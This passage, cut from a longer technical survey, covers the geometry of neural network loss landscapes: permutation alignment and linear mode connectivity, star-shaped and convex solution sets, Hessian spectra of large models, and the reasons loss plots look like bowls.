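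The original ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 95.5 percent, which means that little of the barrier between them remained. For ResNet-50, the repaired midpoint was still 20 percentage points less accurate than the networks at the two ends of the line.

The two ResNet-20 rows differ because the networks normalize their units differently. Batch normalization, the usual choice for ResNets, rescales each unit by averages stored during training, which no longer fit after two networks are merged. Layer normalization recomputes the scale for each input, which makes up for some of the lost variance. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalization, and Jordan and colleagues give this as the reason Ainsworth's ResNets connected without repair.

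A repaired network generally does not lie on the straight line, because the repair changes its weights. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their results go beyond the original conjecture for this reason. The exception is a network with batch normalization after every convolution, where repairing only the outputs of the convolutions amounts to recomputing the stored averages and the trained weights stay on the line. This limited repair brought the ResNet-50 midpoint to 53.2 percent.

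### Where alignment falls short

Large barriers usually remain after alignment in networks of ordinary width. Sonthalia and colleagues found an average barrier of 0.38 in training loss between aligned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, whose loss was about 0.001. The barrier was 1.37 for networks trained with the Adam optimizer and 4.63 for DenseNets, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all ten classes. They propose that the solutions form a star-shaped set even when that set is not convex.

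Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, also found a notable barrier between convolutional networks after alignment. They suggest that SGD with a large learning rate finds solutions that differ by more than the order of their units. Ainsworth and colleagues are more cautious about narrow networks. They suggest that either the matching algorithms miss good orders or the networks have other symmetries that reordering does not cover.

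Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, studied ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at several widths. At the ordinary width and at twice that width, the barriers stayed large after weight matching. At 16 times the ordinary width, they aligned 50 pairs and found that accuracy a tenth of the way from either end of the line was on average 0.18 percentage points higher than at that end. Without alignment, accuracy at the same place was 0.07 points lower than at the end, and moving the same distance in a random direction changed it by less than 0.01 points. So a trained network can have slightly better networks nearby that are not found by moving in random directions.

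Kiss and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations based on simple regularization, such as added noise. The gain was often larger earlier in training. After they removed 95 percent of the weights, which cut accuracy from about 94.5 to 74.6 percent, the gain grew to about 1.5 points.

Even where alignment works, weight matching finds a new order for each pair of networks, whereas the full conjecture requires one order per network that works with all the others. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), existing evidence supports only the pairwise version. The paper provides some first evidence for the stronger version, as barriers among three networks fell with increasing width. It also found that a single reordering can align two networks at each stage of their training.

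Some barriers reflect a real difference in what the networks have learned. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model many times on the same text-classification tasks. The resulting models formed clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them. On specially designed test sentences, models in one cluster relied mainly on which words appeared, while models in another used cues from sentence structure. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so a different order of units probably doesn't explain these barriers.

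### Symmetries beyond reordering

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have symmetries that no reordering can undo. An attention layer multiplies query values by key values to determine how strongly one word influences another. With just one query weight and one key weight, only their product matters. The pairs (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have a product of 1, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of about 1.56. Removing this barrier requires rescaling the weights before averaging them.

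*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus et al., 2025) aligns networks using a class of symmetries that includes reordering units as a special case. Kiss and colleagues credit the paper with the first linear connections between separately trained transformers. Matching units alone had not been enough to connect the GPT-2-style models that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Another approach is to design the network so that its units are not interchangeable, for example by fixing some of each unit's incoming weights at zero, with a different set for each unit. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) found that separately trained networks of this kind often still had high barriers, and that reordering their units lowered the barriers about as much as in ordinary networks.

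Their explanation is that real inputs are highly repetitive. A unit that does not receive one pixel can often recover its value from neighbouring pixels, so different units can still learn the same features. An artificial task used two random numbers as data, each copied to between one and ten inputs. Networks with randomly blocked weights connected when each number appeared only once, but not when each appeared many times.

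Fixing some weights at large random values works better, because a unit then needs much larger trained weights to take over another unit's role. Training tends to keep weights small, so each unit tends to learn the same feature in every run. Using these fixed weights, Bürgin and colleagues connected simple networks on MNIST without any alignment, and ResNets to some degree. How well this worked depended on the data. In experiments with 64 units per layer and two pairs of networks per setting, accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 dimensions, but by only 6.1 points when they varied in 32. The fixed weights also limit which features the network can learn.

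These findings complicate the symmetry counts in the first section, which include only changes that preserve the output for every possible input. When a barrier is measured on real data, a change only needs to roughly preserve the output on the inputs that occur.

### Connecting very wide networks without alignment

Width can also lower the barrier without any reordering. In a toy network with four ReLU units, one solution uses only units 1 and 2, with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another uses only units 3 and 4, with the same weights. All other weights are zero. On the line between the two solutions, units 1 and 2 contribute (1 − t)²x and units 3 and 4 contribute t²x, so the network outputs x/2 at the midpoint. The two solutions no longer cancel each other, but their combined output is too small.

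Halving all of a classifier's outputs does not affect its accuracy, because the largest output remains the largest. It does affect the loss, because the network becomes less confident. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant, called temperature calibration, can correct this.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for very wide networks. At the midpoint between two networks with L layers, the output is close to the sum of the two original outputs, divided by 2ᴸ. Without alignment, midpoint accuracy was 1.3 percentage points below the two networks' average for VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, and 2.7 points below for ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width. After weight matching, the gaps grew to 7.0 and 5.1 points, though results varied considerably between pairs.

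The explanation requires that each network's weights barely respond to the signals inside the other network, which is possible because each network uses only a few of the many available directions in each layer. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encourages such solutions, and the connection failed when Ito and colleagues used weaker weight decay. Entezari and colleagues trained without weight decay, which may partly explain why widening their VGG and ResNet networks did not lower the barriers. Without calibration, the test loss at the midpoint stayed above that of the ends, so the uncalibrated networks in the middle can be accurate and still lie outside the low-loss region.

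A low barrier also doesn't show that the region around the line is wide. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, tested this with Bayesian neural networks, which store a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Predictions are made by drawing many networks at random from these distributions and averaging their outputs. They trained ResNet-20 networks of this kind on CIFAR-10 and interpolated both the means and the standard deviations along the line from one network to another.

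As width increased, the calibrated barrier fell for the single network made of the mean weights but stayed large for the average over 128 sampled networks. At 16 and 32 times the usual width, random sampling reduced accuracy by about 54 percentage points more at the midpoint than at the ends.

The four-unit toy network shows why. At the midpoint, every nonzero weight is half its original size, so random changes of a fixed size are twice as large relative to the weights, or four times as large when both are squared. In the hidden layers of the wide ResNets, Ryum and Kang measured a median factor of just under four for this squared ratio. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint, with smaller reductions towards the ends, removed most of the calibrated barrier.

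The low-loss region around these lines is therefore much narrower near the middle than near the ends, at least for random changes of this kind. The detailed measurements cover only three pairs per width, but networks with batch normalization showed the same gap between the mean network and the sampled average.

### From initialization to the trained network

Researchers also measure the loss on the line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. Ainsworth and colleagues note that several studies have found the loss often falls smoothly and steadily along this line. This pattern alone does not show that the landscape is simple or that training is easy.

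The two-unit toy network shows why this conclusion does not follow. Initial weights are often small, so this example starts from zero. The network outputs t²x at a fraction t of the way from zero to the solution (1, 1, −1, −1), and its average squared error is (1 − t²)², which falls steadily from 1 to 0. The loss falls the same way on the line from zero to the swapped solution, yet the barrier between the two solutions is 1. Gradient descent could not follow either line from zero, because the slope of the loss there is zero in every direction.

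Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested such conclusions on real networks by varying the data, initialization, optimizer and architecture, and comparing the shape of the loss along the line with the network's final performance. The shape, whether it had a barrier or fell steadily, did not reliably indicate how test accuracy changed or how well training had gone.

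## Whether solutions form a convex or star-shaped set

"Star-shaped" can refer to two different claims. The star-domain conjecture of Sonthalia and colleagues is that some special network is linearly connected to every other solution, once their units are suitably reordered. The anchor assumption is that the low-loss region is star-shaped about whichever network training produced. Estimating the volume of the whole region by measuring along straight lines from a trained network relies on the anchor assumption. Both claims hold in a convex region, but a nonconvex region can have a special centre even when straight lines from almost every other solution to much of the region pass outside it. In a plus sign, for example, straight lines from the centre to every other point stay inside the shape, but a line between the tips of two perpendicular arms does not.

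### A case where only one claim is true

Lin and colleagues described the complete zero-loss set for a simple ReLU network, so both claims can be checked exactly. The network sums the outputs of m units, with no outgoing weights. Its target is a sum of M ReLU functions, each applied to a different input coordinate, such as max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) when M = 2. At zero loss, each unit either responds to a single coordinate or has only zero weights, and the weights on each coordinate add up to 1. Two solutions are linearly connected exactly when no unit responds to one coordinate in the first solution and to a different one in the second.

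Three solutions with three units each show what follows. Each pair gives a unit's weights on x₁ and x₂.

| Solution | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A | (½, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, ½) | (0, ½) |

The loss stays at zero on the lines from the compact solution to A and to B. But halfway from A to B, the third unit has weights (¼, ¼), and for the input (1, −1) the network outputs ¾ instead of 1. Reordering the units cannot fix this, because A has two units for x₁ and B has only one.

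The same reasoning works at any width. Every solution has at least one unit for each coordinate, so reordering its units can line it up with the compact solution. The compact solution is therefore a centre of the whole zero-loss set, and the star-domain conjecture is true here. But almost all solutions use all their units, and two such solutions are connected only if they divide their units among the coordinates in the same way, so the anchor assumption is false for almost every solution.

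In their own theorems, Lin and colleagues did not reorder units and looked for a centre of k solutions chosen beforehand. For each coordinate, such a centre needs a unit that all k solutions use for that coordinate. Random solutions all use a given unit for a given coordinate with probability 1/Mᵏ, so the required width grows exponentially with k. With M = 4, their formula guarantees a 99 percent chance of a centre at 101 units for two solutions, about 6,150 for five, and about 6.3 million for ten. Linear networks, which have no activation function, need far less width. For almost any k solutions of a linear network with L layers, more than 1 + k(L − 1) units per layer are enough.

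They also searched for a centre for each group of five trained networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the highest loss averaged 6.21 on straight lines between two of the networks and 0.005 on paths through the centre. However, they fitted the centre to those same five networks, so the result does not show that a low-loss path would connect it to a sixth.

### Searching for a centre with Starlight

Sonthalia and colleagues tested their candidate centres on networks that had played no part in the search. Their algorithm, Starlight, resembles the way Garipov and colleagues trained the bend in a two-segment chain, except that many networks share the same bend:

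1. Train a set of source networks from different random seeds, and choose starting weights θ for the candidate centre.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, reorder the units of every source network to match θ, using weight matching.
3. At each training step, pick a random source network θₙ, a random t between 0 and 1, and a batch of examples. Compute the loss of the network (1 − t)θ + tθₙ.
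4. Adjust θ to lower this loss, leaving the source network unchanged.
5. After training, measure the barriers between θ and a few held-out networks, again after reordering.

With 50 ResNet-18 source networks, the barriers to the source networks fell almost to zero, while those to held-out networks stayed at about 0.08. The table gives training losses and barriers for several settings, all of which used SGD except the one in the second row.

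| Network and data | Loss, ordinary network | Loss, candidate centre | Barrier, two ordinary networks | Barrier, centre to held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| ResNet-18 with Adam, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 1.368 | 0.335 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.515 | 0.131 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.281 | 0.336 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4.634 | 1.729 |
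| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

Starlight cut the barrier by 53 to 80 percent but did not remove it in any of these settings. The conjecture also requires the centre to be a solution, which is doubtful for some candidates. The DenseNet candidate has a loss of 0.157, above the 0.1 threshold that Huang and colleagues used, and the ImageNet candidate has almost twice the loss of an ordinary network.

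ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is the most favourable case for the star-shaped assumption. Barriers between the centre and 15 held-out networks ranged from 0.071 to 0.117, while those between ordinary networks ranged from 0.255 to 0.540. At a threshold of 0.1, some lines from the centre stay inside the low-loss region, but every line between two ordinary networks leaves it. Points near the centre also have low barriers. After random changes of length 16 to the centre's weights, the average barrier was 0.120.

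Better centres may exist, because the barriers were still falling when Sonthalia and colleagues stopped at 50 source networks to limit the compute needed. Weight matching may also fail to find the best order of the units.

Increasing width lowers both the barriers between the centre and ordinary networks and the barriers between ordinary networks. In 22-layer ResNets at one to eight times the usual width, the barrier from the centre was about a third of the barrier between ordinary networks. At eight times the usual width, the two were 0.004 and 0.012. For a fixed tolerance, the star shape therefore appears at a smaller width than convexity does, but when the barriers from the centre are nearly zero, the barriers between ordinary networks are too.

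Sonthalia and colleagues first conjectured that the star shape appears at some fixed fraction of the width that convexity needs. The formal statement in the published version only requires that, for each tolerance, the star shape appears at some large enough width. That would follow from the convexity conjecture, so only the experiments now support the claim that the star shape appears in networks too narrow for convexity.

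### How often an ordinary network is a centre

Sonthalia and colleagues state that most solutions are not centres, and the large barriers between ordinary networks support this. They also counted centres directly in small two-layer networks trained to separate two clusters of points, using both linear networks and networks with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. For each width, they trained 100 copies and counted a copy as a centre if its barriers to all the others were below 0.001.

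| Hidden units | Centres among linear networks | Centres among ELU networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 0% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% |

With 32 units, every trained network was a centre for the other 99. This is the most direct support for anything like the anchor assumption, but the task was very easy and the result only covers lines to other trained networks.

They also give a theorem that, in two-layer linear networks with one input and weight vectors of length 1, a randomly drawn solution becomes a centre for every other solution as width grows. The proof only covers lines to other randomly drawn solutions, and the claim about every solution is false. Suppose the correct slope is ½. A random solution spreads its weights thinly over all units. The network halfway between it and a solution concentrated in one or two units has a slope of about ¼, however the units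 are ordered, because the products of one solution's weights with the other's are close to zero.

### Rare centres in the negative perceptron

Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, studied a model in which centres exist but are extremely rare. The model is a single unit whose N weights form a vector W of length √N, so the possible weights form a sphere. For each of αN random inputs ξ, a solution must satisfy

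W·ξ ≥ κ√N, with κ = −0.5 in their main example.

Since κ is negative, each input rules out a cap smaller than half the sphere. The solutions are the points outside all these caps, and they do not form a convex set. Annesi and colleagues used the shortest arcs on the sphere instead of straight lines, and the share of violated constraints instead of the loss. They calculated barriers for very large N with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics.

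With as many inputs as weights (α = 1), the arc between two randomly drawn solutions always crosses a barrier. A solution is a centre if it would still satisfy every constraint with κ raised to about −0.17. Arcs from such a high-margin solution to almost all others violate no constraints. However, high-margin solutions are exponentially rare, so a randomly drawn solution is almost certainly not a centre.

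SGD with the cross-entropy loss found solutions with higher margins than typical ones, so trained networks are not a random sample of solutions. There were no barriers between independent runs that reached zero error. But solutions with intermediate margins can be connected to each other while barriers separate them from typical solutions, which make up almost all of the volume. Low barriers between trained networks therefore do not show that straight lines from any of them reach most of the region without crossing a barrier.

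The star shape also depends on the number of constraints. As α increased, barriers appeared even between typical solutions and those with the highest margins. They appeared at a lower α for the less robust solutions that the classic perceptron algorithm finds than for those that SGD finds.

### Convex patches from a single training run

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) presents the best evidence for convex patches. Its experiments, which first appeared in 2022, extend the branching experiments of Frankle and colleagues from two copies to many. Yunis took random weighted averages of all the finished copies and compared the training loss of each average with that of the nearest copy.

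The networks were small: LeNet-5 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and a five-layer network with sine activations that reproduced an audio recording. If the copies branched after a certain point in training, nearly all the averages had a lower loss than the nearest copy, while random changes to a copy almost always raised its loss. That point came early, often before the training loss had halved.

The patch is wide in the directions it covers. The copies were about as far from each other as from the point where they branched. In networks with imperfect training accuracy, they often classified different images correctly, so they were not minor variants of one function. Yunis examined 300 copies of LeNet and found no sign that they spanned fewer than 299 dimensions, the most that 300 points can span. But LeNet-5 in its usual form has about 62,000 weights, so the patch covers less than half a percent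 of the dimensions and has zero volume in the full parameter space.

Sampling also leaves much of the patch untested. With uniformly drawn averaging weights, an average of 300 points that are all the same distance from one another is typically only about 6 percent as far from the middle of the patch as the points themselves are. Few samples therefore come near the trained networks, which are at the corners.

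A low-loss patch can be convex even if the loss function is not. The Hessian had small negative eigenvalues almost throughout training, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. Neither these eigenvalues nor the results of a second test of local convexity changed noticeably when branching began to produce convex patches.

### Gradients that point towards the final network

Optimization theory has a condition that would imply the anchor assumption. The restricted secant inequality requires that, for some final point w* and some positive number μ,

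∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖² for every w.

The left side of the inequality has the same sign as the slope of the loss at w in the direction pointing away from w*. If the inequality holds everywhere, the loss rises along every straight line out of w*, so every low-loss region is star-shaped about w*. A companion condition, the error bound, limits the size of the gradient to a fixed multiple of the distance from w*. Under both conditions, gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches w* at a steady rate.

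In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities during real training runs. They trained each network twice in exactly the same way, first to obtain the final weights and then to compare every batch gradient with the direction to those weights. The ratio of the two quantities is the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to the final weights.

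For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine was never negative and mostly stayed between 0.0075 and 0.02. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was above 0.0018 for most of training, with a few negative values near the beginning and end. For a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, it was always positive and exceeded 0.05 after the second pass through the data.

A cosine of 0.01 with the direction to the final network corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, so even the best possible step reduces the distance to that network by only 0.005 percent. This cosine is still much larger than chance, because a random direction in a space of 11 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18, typically has a cosine of about 0.0003.

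Using the final network as w* biases the measurement, however, because the training steps determine where that network is. Guille-Escuret and colleagues show that a step of a random walk in many dimensions has a cosine of about 1/√s with the direction to the walk's end point when s steps remain. With 10,000 steps left that is 0.01, well within the range for CIFAR-10, so a positive cosine alone proves little. They point out that the cosine of a random walk rises sharply towards the end, while that of real networks stays roughly constant for most of training. Two artificial loss functions also produced negative values under the same procedure, so the method does not guarantee a positive result.

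These measurements cover only points on the training path, but the anchor assumption concerns every straight line from the final network. The inequality must fail somewhere on any line that crosses a barrier to another solution, because the loss falls again on the far side.

### How a small bend hides volume

Rescaling gives the low-loss region of a ReLU network a bend for each hidden unit. In the toy network, the slope w₁a₁ may vary between 0.9 and 1.1. Halfway along the line from the weights (1, 1) to their rescaled copy (c, 1/c), the slope is (2 + c + 1/c)/4, which is above 1.1 once c exceeds about 1.86. The same limit applies from any point on the curve of rescaled copies, so the full low-loss region of the toy network has no centre. The star-domain conjecture could still hold, because Sonthalia and colleagues limit it to solutions that SGD can reach.

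A flat ring shows how much volume such bends can hide. Let the ring lie between circles of radius 99 and 101, and start from a point at radius 100. A straight line that just touches the inner circle reaches the furthest point around the ring, at an angle of

arccos(99/100) + arccos(99/101) ≈ 0.341 radians, or 19.5 degrees.

Counting both directions, straight lines reach 39 of the ring's 360 degrees, or less than 11 percent. They cover 8.8 percent of its area, because they span the full 39 degrees only at the outer edge.

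Combining 100 such rings gives a 200-dimensional region in which each point consists of one position in every ring. A straight line stays inside this region only if it stays inside all 100 rings, so the reachable share of the volume is the product of the shares for the individual rings. With a share of 10.9 percent per ring, just under the 11 percent figure, straight lines from a point at radius 100 in every ring reach less than one part in 10⁹⁶ of the volume. With the exact areas, they reach about one part in 10¹⁰⁶.

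Bends can also make the larger of two regions look smaller. Cutting each ring open and straightening it gives a strip 2 wide and about 628 long, with the same area. A product of 100 strips has the same volume as the product of rings, but it is convex, so straight lines from any point in it reach all of it. Measuring along straight lines would therefore make the product of strips look about 10¹⁰⁶ times larger than the product of rings, and it would still look larger if its true volume were a trillion times smaller.

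## Regions wide in some directions and thin in others

Each ring in that example is 2 wide and about 628 long. Measurements suggest that the low-loss regions of real networks have far more uneven proportions. Informally, a region is called a pancake if it is thin in a few directions and wide in many, and a filament if it is long in a few directions and thin in the rest.

"Thread" and "sheet" have no exact definitions, and the same region can fit both, depending on the scale. A paper ribbon 100 centimetres long, 1 centimetre wide and 0.01 centimetres thick looks like a thread from across a room and like a sheet from close up. Within a thousandth of a centimetre of the ribbon's centre, there is paper in every direction.

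### Curvature measurements

In the ellipsoid picture, the half-width along each Hessian eigenvector is √(2ε/λ), so the region is thinner in directions with larger eigenvalues λ. One reason to expect few thin directions is that similar training examples constrain the same combination of weights, as the extra examples of f(x) = x do in the toy network. Such examples can make the region thinner in directions where it is already thin, but they don't add new thin directions.

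Early measurements on image classifiers fit this expectation. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) summarizes them as showing that a classifier with C classes had C directions of high positive curvature. The boundary between thin and wide directions is not always so clear. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the eigenvalues of trained networks approximately follow a power law, in which the k-th largest is proportional to 1/kˢ. If s = 1, the 10,000th direction is 100 times as wide as the first, and the width increases gradually between them.

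The Hessian of a large language model has too many eigenvalues to compute them all. The Lanczos method estimates their distribution by starting from a random direction and repeatedly multiplying it by the Hessian, which doesn't require constructing the full matrix. Ten steps give ten representative curvatures, each with a weight that estimates the share of eigenvalues near it. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) applied this method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its own larger model.

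| Text | Most negative curvature | Curvature at the central peak | Most positive curvature | Weight outside the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | −82,222 | 0.0145 | 21,408 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| RealNews | −72,160 | 0.0000011 | 23,686 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The weight outside the peak corresponds to about 50 directions out of 70 billion on WikiText and about 26 on RealNews. With ε = 0.01, the half-width in the most positively curved direction is about 0.001. In nearly all other directions, it is 1.2 by the first estimate and 133 by the second. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of its half-widths, so this disagreement compounds across billions of dimensions. Granziol expects another random start on WikiText would probably put the peak much closer to zero, and notes that the method cannot distinguish exactly flat directions from nearly flat ones.

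The large negative eigenvalues mean that the loss on these texts curves steeply downwards in some directions, which is unusual for a trained model. The choice of text may partly explain this. For Pythia-12B, whose training data are public, the negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample of those data but remained on a different dataset. The thin directions also depend on the text. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had outliers on real news but none on random data.

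In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) measured Hessian eigenvalues of an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion weights and again found extremely large negative ones. They call the result only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model. Their method compares gradients at two points a small step apart, and its results depend on the step size. On Pythia-160M, isolated large eigenvalues appeared for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Rounding errors dominate when the step is too small, and a large step averages the curvature over a longer distance.

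They also found that the thin directions involve weights from more than one layer. Ignoring the interactions between layers produced an error 94 percent as large as the quantity they were estimating in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, and 121 percent as large in a fine-tuned DeepSeek coding model. A box with edges parallel to the weight axes, like the one Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used, would fit such a tilted region badly.

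Part of the pattern can come from the architecture alone. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives exact counts of large, smaller and zero eigenvalues for networks without activation functions. Suppose every layer stretches vectors by the same factor in r directions and shrinks all others to zero. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and r = 2, the outputs respond to the weights through 100 directions, of which 4 have large eigenvalues, 32 have smaller ones and 64 have eigenvalues of zero. In a network with L layers, the large eigenvalues are about L times the smaller ones.

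The proportions also change during training. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained language models with 93 and 170 million weights, the largest eigenvalues rose steeply after the first update and then fell sharply early in training (*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, 2026).

### Directions that training leaves unchanged

A Hessian describes the loss only near one network's weights. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) examines the whole training run. The training Jacobian is a matrix that describes how the trained weights change when the starting weights shift slightly. For a loss of ½λx², training for a time t in very small steps multiplies x by e^(−λt). A shift in the starting value therefore shrinks toward zero if the direction is curved (λ > 0), and is multiplied by exactly 1 if it is flat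 (λ = 0). In a real network, the singular values of the Jacobian correspond to these factors.

Belrose and Scherlis computed the full matrix for a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. Roughly 500 were larger, so training amplified shifts in those directions, and about 750 were smaller. Most singular values were also close to 1 in a LeNet-5 with 61,706 weights. When they shifted the starting weights by up to 1,000 in one of the unchanged directions, training left the shift almost unaltered.

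The width of such a direction depends on the inputs. Moving the trained network in the unchanged directions had virtually no effect on its predictions for new digits, but on white noise it had about as much effect as moving in other directions. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it cannot affect the training loss, but they can affect predictions for images where that pixel is lit. When the network was trained on white noise, very few singular values were close to 1. The wide directions of a low-loss region can therefore contain networks that make similar predictions on familiar inputs but different ones on unfamiliar inputs.

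Work on language models compares a similar landscape to a river valley. *AMUSE* (2026), a paper on optimizers, describes a few high-curvature directions as steep walls and the many others as a flatter floor where most useful progress happens. *Through the River* (2025) cites evidence that removing movement along the steep directions does not slow learning. This is compatible with Belrose and Scherlis's finding that training made no progress when confined to the 3,000 unchanged directions, because training does not use those directions at all, whereas the valley floor includes slightly curved directions that matter over long distances.

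The floor can also bend. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) gives the example

L(x₁, x₂) = (x₂ − sin x₁)² − αx₁, with α ≥ 0.

With α = 0, the points with loss below 0.01 form an infinitely long strip, 0.2 high, around the sine curve. A straight line from the origin, tangent to the curve there, leaves the strip at x₁ ≈ 0.85.

### The wedge model

In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) model the low-loss set as a union of wedges, each long in n of the D directions and short in the other s = D − n. In their toy version, each wedge is a box whose long sides run along n of the coordinate axes, with one box for every choice of n axes. The toy loss is the distance to the nearest wedge, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the s coordinates closest to zero.

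With D = 3 and n = 2, the wedges are the three coordinate planes, and the loss is the distance to the nearest plane. The points (5, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (2.5, 3.5, 1) has a loss of 1. A path through (0, 3, 0) keeps the loss at zero, because it switches planes where they intersect.

The model reproduces the known combination of low loss on curved paths and high loss on straight lines. Fort and Jastrzebski also tested its more specific predictions on small convolutional networks.

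| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A low-loss path leaves the straight line in one direction in its first half and in another in its second half | The deviations were aligned within each half and nearly perpendicular between halves |
| There are more short directions where wedges meet | The count was about 300 at a trained network and higher in the middle of a path |
| More than two networks can share a low-loss surface | They found surfaces connecting about ten networks, with more short directions the more networks they connected |
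| Averaging weights fails when the networks are on different wedges | Averages of networks from one training run did poorly when a high learning rate moved the network far between them, and well at a low rate |

Another prediction is that a random flat slice of the parameter space should hit a wedge once the slice has s dimensions, because two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. The count of 300 was close to the number of dimensions that earlier researchers had needed to train a convolutional network inside such a slice.

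*How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) confirmed that training in random slices goes abruptly from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding at a threshold dimension. But the threshold was higher for lower target losses and lower when training started from a lower loss. If a fixed number of short directions set the threshold, it would not depend on the starting point. The paper explains the threshold by how large the low-loss set appears from the starting point, using a theorem that does not require wedges. Success in random slices is therefore weak evidence for the wedge model in particular.

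Benton and colleagues' simplexes support the prediction about shared surfaces, but other later findings require corrections to the wedge model. The work on reordering units showed that much of the barrier between separately trained networks can come from the order of their units, which calls into question Fort and Jastrzebski's suggestion that each wedge represents a particular family of functions. A power-law spectrum has no clean division into long and short directions. The toy version also has a centre at the origin, since every box contains it, whereas a real network with all weights at zero has learned nothing.

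### A filament in a single ReLU unit

The toy wedges are also straight, while rescaling bends the low-loss region of a ReLU network. The smallest example is a single unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, trained on x = 1 with correct output 1. For positive w, its loss is

L(v, w) = ½(vw − 1)².

The loss is zero on the hyperbola vw = 1. At any point on this curve, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the curve and v² + w² across it. The loss is below 0.005 where vw is between 0.9 and 1.1, which is the strip from the first section. The rows of the table are for points progressively farther out along the strip. The last column gives the distance one can move from the curve along its tangent before leaving the strip.

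| w | v | Curvature across the strip | Half-width of the strip | Reach along the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.071 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.010 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 32 |

The strip has infinite area because each tenfold increase in w makes it ten times as long and a tenth as wide, which adds the same area again. The ellipsoid approximation gets the shape wrong because it has infinite half-width along the tangent, while the strip bends away from that line after a finite distance.

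*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* proves that the low-loss region has infinite volume for networks with one hidden layer of any size. The proof rescales a small box of low-loss networks by larger and larger factors, producing infinitely many copies that do not overlap. If the two layers have equally many weights, every copy has the same volume. Otherwise, rescaling in the right direction makes the copies grow.

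A hundred independent units of this kind give a region with 100 long directions and 100 thin ones. Adding 10,000 weights that do not affect the loss makes the region a pancake, wide in most directions and thin in only 100, although each unit still contributes a filament.

### Why loss plots look like bowls

The usual way to picture such a region is a two-dimensional slice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, choose two random directions δ and η and plot

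f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

around the trained network θ*. They first rescale each random direction so that the part belonging to each filter, the group of weights that feeds one unit or feature, is as long as that filter in the trained network. Without this step, rescaling the network's weights would change how wide the minimum looks. For several common image classifiers, the plots show a smooth, nearly round bowl.

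Böttcher and Wheeler (2023), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, explain why such plots can mislead. If the entries of δ are independent standard normal numbers, the curvature along δ is

λ₁g₁² + … + λₙgₙ²,

where the λᵢ are the Hessian eigenvalues and the gᵢ are again standard normal. Each gᵢ² averages 1, so the expected curvature is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The same is true for η, and the mixed term averages zero. On average, the plot is therefore equally curved in every direction: a bowl if the sum is positive, a dome if it is negative.

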